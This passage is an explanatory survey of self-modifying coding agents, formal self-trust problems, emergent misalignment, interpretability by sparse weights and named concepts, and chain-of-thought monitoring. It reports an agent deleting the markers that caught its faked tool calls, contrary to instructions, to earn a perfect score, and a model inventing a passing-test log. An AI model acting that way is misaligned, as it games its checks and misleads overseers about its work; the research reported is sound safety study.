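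Two edits had nearly the same aim of letting the agent change part of a file. One kept the old editing command and added options for changing lines or words, and the agent with this edit solved 23.3 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks. The other replaced the old command with a simpler one that swaps one exact passage for another, and the agent with that edit solved 40.5 per cent. A programmer might have preferred the simpler design, but would have struggled to predict a gap of 17 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the code shows that the second agent had already inherited the ability to view part of a file and the first had not.

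The effect of an edit also depends on the model that uses the code. Zhang and colleagues ran the original program and the best one with other models. The score rose from 23 to 33 per cent with OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both comparisons used the same two programs, so nobody could have worked out the difference in gains from the code alone.

Scores were also an imperfect guide to which edits would lead to better agents. Twice on the path to the best SWE-bench agent, an edit lowered the score, but later agents built on that edit and outscored all their ancestors.

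The best-known edit came from a separate experiment on faked tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record to read, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes a fake log of passing tests in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The agent then read the log and wrongly treated its code as tested.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. They scored agents from 0 to 2, with higher scores for avoiding imitation and for actually using the tools, and ran the system for 150 rounds. One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the score. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two edits, but one of them removed the markers, which the instructions had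 said not to change. The model could then keep inventing results undetected.

A comment in the offending code describes the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who knew what the markers were for could have seen the problem before the agent ran, but one who had never heard of the detector would probably have taken the change for routine tidying. Sakana AI says the complete record of changes let the researchers catch the problem quickly, though the agent had already received its perfect score by then.

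Because the code was readable, people could find the cause of the suspicious result, and they could have prevented it with a simple program that rejected any edit to the markers. They would not have needed to predict how the agent would behave. But such a program works only for code that people already know they need to protect.

### Predicting which edits will help

Later systems try to make better forecasts about edits. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report that an agent's score on coding tasks can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Their system therefore judges an agent partly by its whole lineage. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, use a version that counts the tests passed (s) and failed (f) by an agent and its descendants. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution whose average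 is

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

The agent with the highest number produces the next descendant. An agent whose lineage has passed 30 tests and failed 18 has an average of 31/50, or 0.62. A new agent with no results has an average of 0.5 whatever its code contains, because this method ignores the text of an edit.

Darzi and colleagues tried to use that text. They had a model summarise each edit as 1,536 numbers, reduced these at random to eight, e₁ to e₈, and fitted

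predicted score = b + w₀ × (ancestor's score) + w₁e₁ + … + w₈e₈

to 96 edits that they had already tested. On edits left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ranking. Part of even this weak relation may come from the ancestor's score. On the other hand, each measured score came from four attempts at only 16 tasks, and noise in the measurements would make any forecast look worse.

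A weak forecast can still be useful for choosing among eight candidate edits. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, the search that used the edits' text ended with an agent that solved 87.0 per cent of unseen problems. A search that used only the ancestor's score reached 84.2 per cent, and the original agent solved 81.2 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same comparison gave 86.6 and 85.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forecasts do not require anyone to understand the edits, since the eight numbers are random mixtures with no meaning a person could name.

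*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses an earlier step, choosing what to change. In most such systems, an agent edits itself after looking at one of its own attempts at a task, usually a failed one. This system first compares several agents' attempts at the same task. The comparison gives the agent better evidence about which habits cause success, but the result still needs testing.

### Agents that edit the way they improve

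The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that proposed its edits. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure into the code the agent can rewrite. They tested the system on tasks beyond programming, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Its accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, but it started at 0 only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

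The system also became better at improving agents. The researchers used the improvement procedures it had developed on paper reviews and robot training to build agents that grade mathematical proofs. When they transferred only the improvement procedure, the best agents after 50 rounds typically matched expert graders 62 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent with the original procedure.

The features the agents added included a program that tracked scores over time and a permanent memory for conclusions and plans. One stored note records that generation 64 judged 61 per cent of papers correctly. Two generations later, accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent and the agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers. The note attributes the drop to an edit that "over-corrected" and lists a target of 62 to 64 per cent for the next version. The agent that wrote the edit misjudged its effect despite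 having full access to its own code and records.

Notes that an agent writes for itself change its later behaviour without changing the model's weights. People can read them as easily as code, so they are useful evidence about why the agent made its next edit. But a note can be wrong, and later versions may build on the mistake, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its fake test log.

*Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still slow enough to audit, since its 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or fewer than six edits a day. Live-SWE-Agent's changes are harder to review before use because, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modifies its own tools while it works on a task. The code that people approved at the start may therefore have changed by the time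 the task is finished.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring or the method of choosing ancestors. The researchers kept the scoring and selection fixed partly for safety, and would like later versions to be able to edit them. Explanations of scoring and selection, which are among the few parts of the system that cannot change, could then become outdated.

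### Changing only after a proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a much stricter design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility, which is a number that measures success, such as the total reward it expects to receive. It then searches for a new program and a proof that

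expected utility of switching now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

When it finds one, it switches. Leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching, so the machine rejects a small improvement if waiting for a better one has higher expected utility.

If the axioms are true, people can predict that each switch to a new version will increase expected utility, even without knowing what future versions will look like. But the machine must forgo improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests.

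Proofs also don't protect against a badly chosen goal. Suppose a Gödel machine's utility were the 0-to-2 score for avoiding faked tool use. Removing the markers raises that score, so the machine might well prove this and remove them.

### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when an agent wants to approve a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose that an agent acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that would follow the same policy with the same axioms. The agent does not yet know what the successor will do, so it cannot check the actions one by one. It needs a general guarantee, for every claim P, that

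if T proves P, then P is true

Now let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, the guarantee means that T never proves "0 = 1", and so that T is consistent. Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalizes this result to any claim P. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself. The agent can therefore trust only those of its successor's conclusions that it could have reached itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner.

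An agent "tiles" if it can produce successors that keep its goals and can produce such successors in turn. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes the Löbian obstacle as an agent's inability to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013. Agents can avoid it by approving only successors with weaker axioms than their own, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

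*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers limiting what the successor may do. The successor could be allowed only to find proofs, and the first agent would check each one before acting. For an agent that edits itself, the limit could be a ban on changing certain parts of its code. The hyperagents' fixed scoring is a practical restriction of the same kind, though the researchers did not introduce it to solve a problem in logic.

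Other researchers have changed how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties.

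The Löbian obstacle may not matter much for current systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids it by never proving anything about its successors, but this also leaves it without any guarantee about them. If people keep the part that approves changes outside the agent's control, they may be able to establish useful properties without solving the general problem. The obstacle is more serious for an agent that rewrites everything, including its own standards of proof.

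### Properties that survive rewriting

Vingean reflection means reasoning about a system, such as a smarter version of oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the reasoning behind the chess engine example to self-improvement. An agent cannot predict every action of a smarter successor, so it has to reason about the successor in more general terms. MIRI studied agents that rely on formal proofs because it considered them the best available model of such reasoning, not because it expected real agents to work that way.

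LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives a rule for reasoning about an agent's successor, which is to make statements about all or some of its actions but never about a specific one. The rule allows "every file it edits will be in this folder" but not "at step 40 it will edit this file". A statement about all actions can stay true through any number of rewrites, as long as the agent can't change whatever makes it true.

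Both self-editing systems ran under such limits, in sandboxes (isolated environments) with restricted access to files and networks. Like the permission system that protects a database, a sandbox without flaws stops every version of the agent from changing files outside it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that could verify this property for every possible rewrite by examining its code, but people can examine the sandbox instead.

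Sandboxes work well for ruling out particular actions, but they help much less with properties such as honesty, which the faked tests and missing markers called into question. A sandbox cannot stop an agent from making false statements while still allowing true ones.

### Models that train themselves

People can read the edits an agent makes to its own code. When an agent changes its weights, people can read the training data and compare every weight before and after, but neither directly shows what the model has learned.

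In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage and wrote notes on it, such as a list of its implications. A program trained the model on the notes, then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. The researchers rewarded notes that led to better answers, so the model learned to write more useful notes.

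Without training on notes about the passages, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 32.7 per cent of the questions about them correctly. Training on its ordinary notes raised the score to 39.7 per cent. Training on the notes it had learned to write raised it to 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent it achieved with notes from GPT-4.1, a far more capable model. But after a series of updates, the model became worse at answering questions about earlier passages. A reader could tell from the notes what each update was meant to teach, but not what it would make the model forget.

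### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported a more worrying side effect. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

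In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the code had the same flaws. Broad misalignment apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character, not just on what the code did.

Anyone could have read all the training material in advance, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits. Yet *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. This result is strong evidence that people cannot reliably forecast the effects of training by reading the examples, and that a model's past good behaviour is little indication of how it will behave after an update.

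### Forecasting a change of character

Measurements inside the model can do better. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied three traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They found each trait's pattern of internal activity, or persona vector, with the averaging method researchers also use to find the pattern for honesty.

To forecast the effect of a training set before any training, the researchers measured how far its answers lay along the trait's vector. They then subtracted the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie much further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own answers, training should make the model more sycophantic.

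The forecasts tracked the later changes well in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also worked on real conversations between users and chatbots, where they flagged some harmful examples that a language model had missed. The distance a model had moved along a vector after training correlated with how strongly it showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Adding the vector to the model's activity during training also reduced the change in the trait, because the weights then needed to move less in that direction.

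This is a clear case of structural knowledge improving a prediction about a system that did not exist yet. The method doesn't fully solve the problem that emergent misalignment raised, because someone has to name a trait before measuring it. Chen and colleagues already knew that narrow training could make a model malicious. A developer in 2024 who didn't know this might not have thought to check coding examples for signs of evil.

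### How long an interpretation stays valid

A persona vector is only useful for monitoring a model after training if it still represents the same trait. The strong correlations suggest that it did in these experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, offers similar evidence. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare a model before and after the kind of training that Betley and colleagues had studied. One of the features that became more active was associated with toxic characters, and it helped predict which models would be misaligned.

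*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tests more directly how well an old SAE fits a changed model. CLIP models link images with text, and fine-tuning means further training for a particular task. The researchers used two fine-tuning methods that discourage large changes to the model. An SAE from before the fine-tuning still accounted for at least 75 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity afterwards. With the method that discourages adding or removing features, the model kept most of its features but gave more weight to those that mattered for the new task.

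A list of features can thus remain largely correct while forecasts based on it go wrong, because the same features now affect the answer differently. The result also comes from a favourable case, because both methods deliberately kept the model close to the original. It does not show how well an SAE would fit a model after long training without such limits.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses SAEs made for Google's Gemma 3 1B language model to look for the features that training on each of four tasks disrupts. The paper attributes any change in the SAE features to the model, because the SAE stays fixed. This inference is sound, but a fixed SAE has no feature for something the model has newly learned, so researchers also need to check how much of the new activity the SAE fails to reconstruct.

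It is safest to assume that an interpretation holds only for the version of the model it was tested on, and to retest it after each update. Some tests are quick to repeat. The researchers who worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines could insert "@@" into a few paragraphs after every update and check whether it still disrupted the model's character count. If it didn't, they would know their account needed revision, though finding the new mechanism could take as much work as finding the old one.

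## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

Developers can train a model so that its mechanism is easier to read, instead of searching for the mechanism once the model is finished. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero. A zero weight connects nothing, so each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

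### How the training works

The models are transformers that predict the next token in Python code. Training begins with every weight in use. After each update to the weights, the training program keeps only those furthest from zero in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

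To find the circuit for a task, the researchers froze the weights and trained an on/off switch for each small part of the network, such as a neuron. This second round of training penalised wrong answers and every switch left on. A part that is off stays at its average value, so it carries no information about the current text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They then counted the circuit's connections, meaning the nonzero weights between the parts still on.

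On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model depends on those parts.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Each place in the list is called a channel. An attention head uses these numbers to compute a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token so far. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query, and copies their values to the current token.

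The circuit for quotation marks starts with two neurons in the first layer, a detector and a classifier. The detector is positive for any opening quotation mark, single or double. The classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector's output as its key and the classifier's output as its value.

Suppose the text so far is `print('hello`. In round numbers, the opening quote mark has a key of 1 and a value of −1, and every other token has 0 for both. The query at the end of the text is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its −1. A negative number makes the model close the string with a single mark. If the string had opened with a double mark, the head would have copied +1.

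The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its central components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Predicting that long lists would fool the model

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with "]" or "]]". A flat list such as [1, 2, 3] needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as 1, 2, 3 needs two. Some channels mark each opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks by attending equally to all the tokens so far. If the average is above a threshold, a second head makes the model write "]]".

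Averaging is a poor way to count, because the result also depends on the length of the text. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, one bracket among n tokens adds only 1/n to the average. Here is how this could go wrong with an invented threshold of 0.06:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | "]" | "]" |
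| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]]" | "]]" |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]" | "]]" |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | "]]" | "]" |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and the model made both. They tested the long lists on the complete model, and its errors closely followed the shrinking average.

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the researchers had used a mechanism found in one model to find a weakness in others that nobody had analysed. This doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets by averaging, since a weak model might do badly on long lists for other reasons. But understanding the mechanism helped identify which unusual inputs to try, as it did with the "@@" marker that disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks.

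### Circuits that misrepresent the model

The switches can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, writing "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten parts.

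A more worrying result came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori found the circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81 per cent of such sentences, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed Drori's test got nearly all of them wrong, so anyone who relied on one of these circuits would have mispredicted the model.

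Drori attributes the unfaithful circuits to the search method rather than to sparse training. A search that rewards only small size and correct answers can switch off parts whose effects cancel out. Drori also set the discarded parts to zero instead of to their average values, and suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. A commenter suggested having an adversary choose which discarded parts to switch back on, so that a circuit passes only if it works regardless of what those parts do. The bracket circuit has already passed a different test, in which a prediction about long lists, based on the circuit, held in the complete model.

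### Explaining one weight at a time

In sparse models, researchers can also study a single weight's function without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote short rules for when the weight matters. One rule is that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

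They scored each rule by how much of the weight's effect it accounts for:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) ÷ (L_without − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_without is its loss without the weight, and L_rule is its loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. If these were 2.00, 2.10 and 2.01 (real effects are far smaller), the rule would recover 90 per cent of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule must recover at least 75 per cent and its opposite at most 25 per cent, and the rule may apply to no more than half of the text.

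On text the language model had not seen, about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed the test reliably, as did 9.6 per cent in a sparse model by Drori. In two dense models, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent passed reliably. One neuron that responds to numbers had separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

These results clearly favour sparse models, but they leave most of the nonzero weights unexplained. Some pass rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it does.

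Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core attached to a dense output stage. Drori mentions connections to a separate dense model during training, but no dense output stage.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts code, and interpretability by how small its circuits are. If a model's total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed instead, a larger model does better on both measures, because more possible connections are available during training. Training for longer improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

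The trade-off curve therefore improves with size, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

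Gao and colleagues also could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as challenging. In a comment on the forum post that announced the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and an attention head. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need AI to help read them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

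### Applying the method to ordinary models

One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to interpret a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's classifier channel to indicate a single mark. Applying this change to the dense model through the bridge made it much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

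Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do without the second model. They replace each table of weights W in a trained model with a product of two tables that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each intermediate unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so people can trace it like a part of a sparse model. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron tables in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in this way and then adjusted the remaining weights. The adjusted model predicted text as well as one they had trained to be sparse from the start, with a loss of 3.44 against 3.45, and needed less than 1 per cent as much training text. They also replaced single tables in a model with 27 billion parameters.

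Obtaining sparse circuits this way takes far fewer resources. But the product only approximates the original weights, so researchers still have to check that a circuit they find in it predicts what the original model does.

### Whether legibility has to cost capability

The case for building legible systems depends on three separate questions: whether legibility reduces capability, whether it makes systems safer, and whether a weaker but legible system is safer in practice when competitors deploy stronger ones.

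In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, and that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She was writing mainly about tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as a person's age. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 pieces of information. She argued that such results are to be expected because, if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

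Later tests have supported her view on this kind of data. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of readable model, which make predictions by adding up a separate curve for each column, with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Language is a harder case because a single text fragment or neuron value usually means little on its own. The drawbacks of sparsity depend heavily on what developers make sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active at once. Its main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and at most eight per layer are active for any token. Another language model wrote descriptions of sampled neurons, then used them to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were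 right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues also fitted a formula to 35 small models:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is proportional to the number of neurons in a layer, and K is the maximum number that can be active. Making the layers 2.3 times as wide roughly offsets the increase in loss from cutting K from 64 to 8. But the more legible model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. These models were trained only on simple children's stories, and the formula may not hold for larger models.

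In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models and removed most of the links through which attention moves information between tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44 per cent of these links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 4 per cent lower, on average. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The neurons stayed dense, so only the links between tokens became easier to read.

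Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to an image classifier made its neurons more readable, which also counts against a universal trade-off between readability and performance. The enormous amount of extra compute that weight sparsity requires is therefore due to the demanding kind of readability it aims for, and partly to the limits of today's chips.

### Language models built around readable concepts

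Another approach is to make a language model express its predictions through concepts that people have named. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model of this kind with about 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company first built a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. During training, the model learned both to predict the words in each passage and to estimate which concepts apply to it.

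The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. People can therefore see how much each named concept raised or lowered a word's score, and can strengthen or weaken that concept. But an ordinary transformer still computes how strongly each concept applies, and that computation is no easier to interpret than before.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, to measure how much the layer reduces performance. They report that the reduction is small and doesn't change with scale, and that larger models matched the named concepts better. The finished model scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the layer's effect, because the other models' extra computation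 may explain their lead. The experiments with and without the layer are better evidence, though they come from the company that built the model and stop far below frontier scale.

### Whether legibility brings safety

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that people correct harmful answers by finding the concepts that contributed to them, then suppressing those concepts while the model runs. One of its examples is a prompt that leads the model to give instructions for explosives.

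An independent test was much less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. It recognised 47 of the 132 hazards in cases that doctors had written for the test. The researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but turned 25 of the 47 correct answers into misses, leaving 39 hazards recognised, and adjusting random concepts instead did no worse.

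One possible reason is that much of the information reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can make such adjustments ineffective. They also scored answers by keyword search, which may have missed some changes.

They found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, but the model's answers identified only 45 per cent of the dangerous cases. The score may be partly misleading, because doctors had written most of the dangerous cases while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two sources apart. When the researchers used the model's internal activity to steer it, the best setting corrected 24 per cent of its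 misses but made 6 per cent of its correct answers wrong.

Legibility has helped people find problems more than it has helped them fix them. The bracket circuit revealed a weakness, and readable code showed why one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had a perfect score. But an attacker could also use the bracket circuit to write a list that fools the model. Legibility makes a system safer only if its developers act on what they learn before attackers do.

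### Who bears the cost

Even if legibility makes a system safer, people benefit only if they use it. Suppose two developers each handle 50 million requests a year, and both systems cause serious harm 3 times per million requests, or 300 times a year in total. One developer then switches to a legible but weaker system that causes serious harm once per million requests. If all its users stay, the total falls to 200. If four-fifths of them move to the competitor, the total is 10 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 280, so most of the benefit is lost. If the larger market share also encouraged the competitor to take more risks, and its rate rose from 3 to just over 3.2 per million, the total would return to 300.

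The developer who switches pays for the extra computation and loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others. The same problem could arise over keeping models' written reasoning readable. If a rule applied to every competitor, they would share the cost. Basu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice malfunctions, but they doubt that noticing an error is enough to correct it.

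A weaker system can also be more dangerous because it makes more mistakes. Across all 400 of Basu and colleagues' cases, Steerling-8B raised false alarms on 31 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen. It also recognised fewer hazards, though that difference could be due to chance. The models differ in many ways besides legibility, so the comparison doesn't show that legibility caused the mistakes, but a hospital choosing between them would still have to take them into account. The balance may be different for catastrophic risks. METR based its judgement about Anthropic's models mainly on their limited abilities, and by that reasoning weakness is a protection as long as nobody deploys a stronger system.

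OpenAI's sparse models avoid this competition because nobody expects them to replace frontier models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the expense a "terrible cost" and accepts the drawback of having to train special models in order to get clean circuits. He and his colleagues would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn from them which circuits to look for in stronger systems. They also suggest using bridges to study a frontier model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception. A laboratory could pay for this out of its research budget without giving its customers a weaker product. So far, the bridges have worked only on small models, on tasks involving quotation marks and colons.

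## Reasoning written in words and reasoning kept inside the model

Bridges to sparse models let researchers read a few small mechanisms, but a frontier model's chain of thought already describes much harder work in ordinary language. Writing out its reasoning also makes a model more capable, whereas sparse weights make it need more compute to run. However, the description may be false, and newer models depend less on written reasoning.

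### Why long reasoning has passed through text

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay about an OpenAI model, cites an estimate of about 400 sequential operations for one pass through GPT-3. Attention lets a model reuse internal values from earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced, so this does not raise the limit. To reason for longer, the model has to write tokens and read them back.

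When a model can do more of its work in one pass, people can read less of that work. For example, Michel's rule for the five-state busy beaver champion takes fourteen updates to get from 0 to 12,284. A model that could do only one update per pass would have to write down all thirteen numbers in between. A model that could do ten would reach 1,584 internally and would have to write down only that number before doing the last four updates in a second pass. A model that could do all fourteen in one pass would not have to write down any of the numbers in between.

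Text can also help a model without describing its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition maths problems immediately and got about 77 per cent right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the model more tokens over which to spread its computation.

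In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and several other organisations published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It described written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety because people can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The statement acknowledged that this method, like every other known method, misses some misbehaviour, and advised developers to consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to monitor written reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the statement also asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models, and that developers file this report with the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

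### Replacing words with vectors

To write a token, a model reduces its last layer's vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, to one choice from its vocabulary, and so discards most of what it has just computed. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, a 2024 paper by Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta, describes a method called Coconut that feeds this vector straight back in as the next input instead of converting it to a token. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to words and gives its answer. The researchers trained the model on written solutions, replacing more of the written steps with vectors at each stage of training.

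They tested Coconut on GPT-2, which was already an old and small model:

| Task | Accuracy with written reasoning | Accuracy with Coconut | Average tokens or vectors produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 written, 8 with Coconut |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 written, 14 with Coconut |

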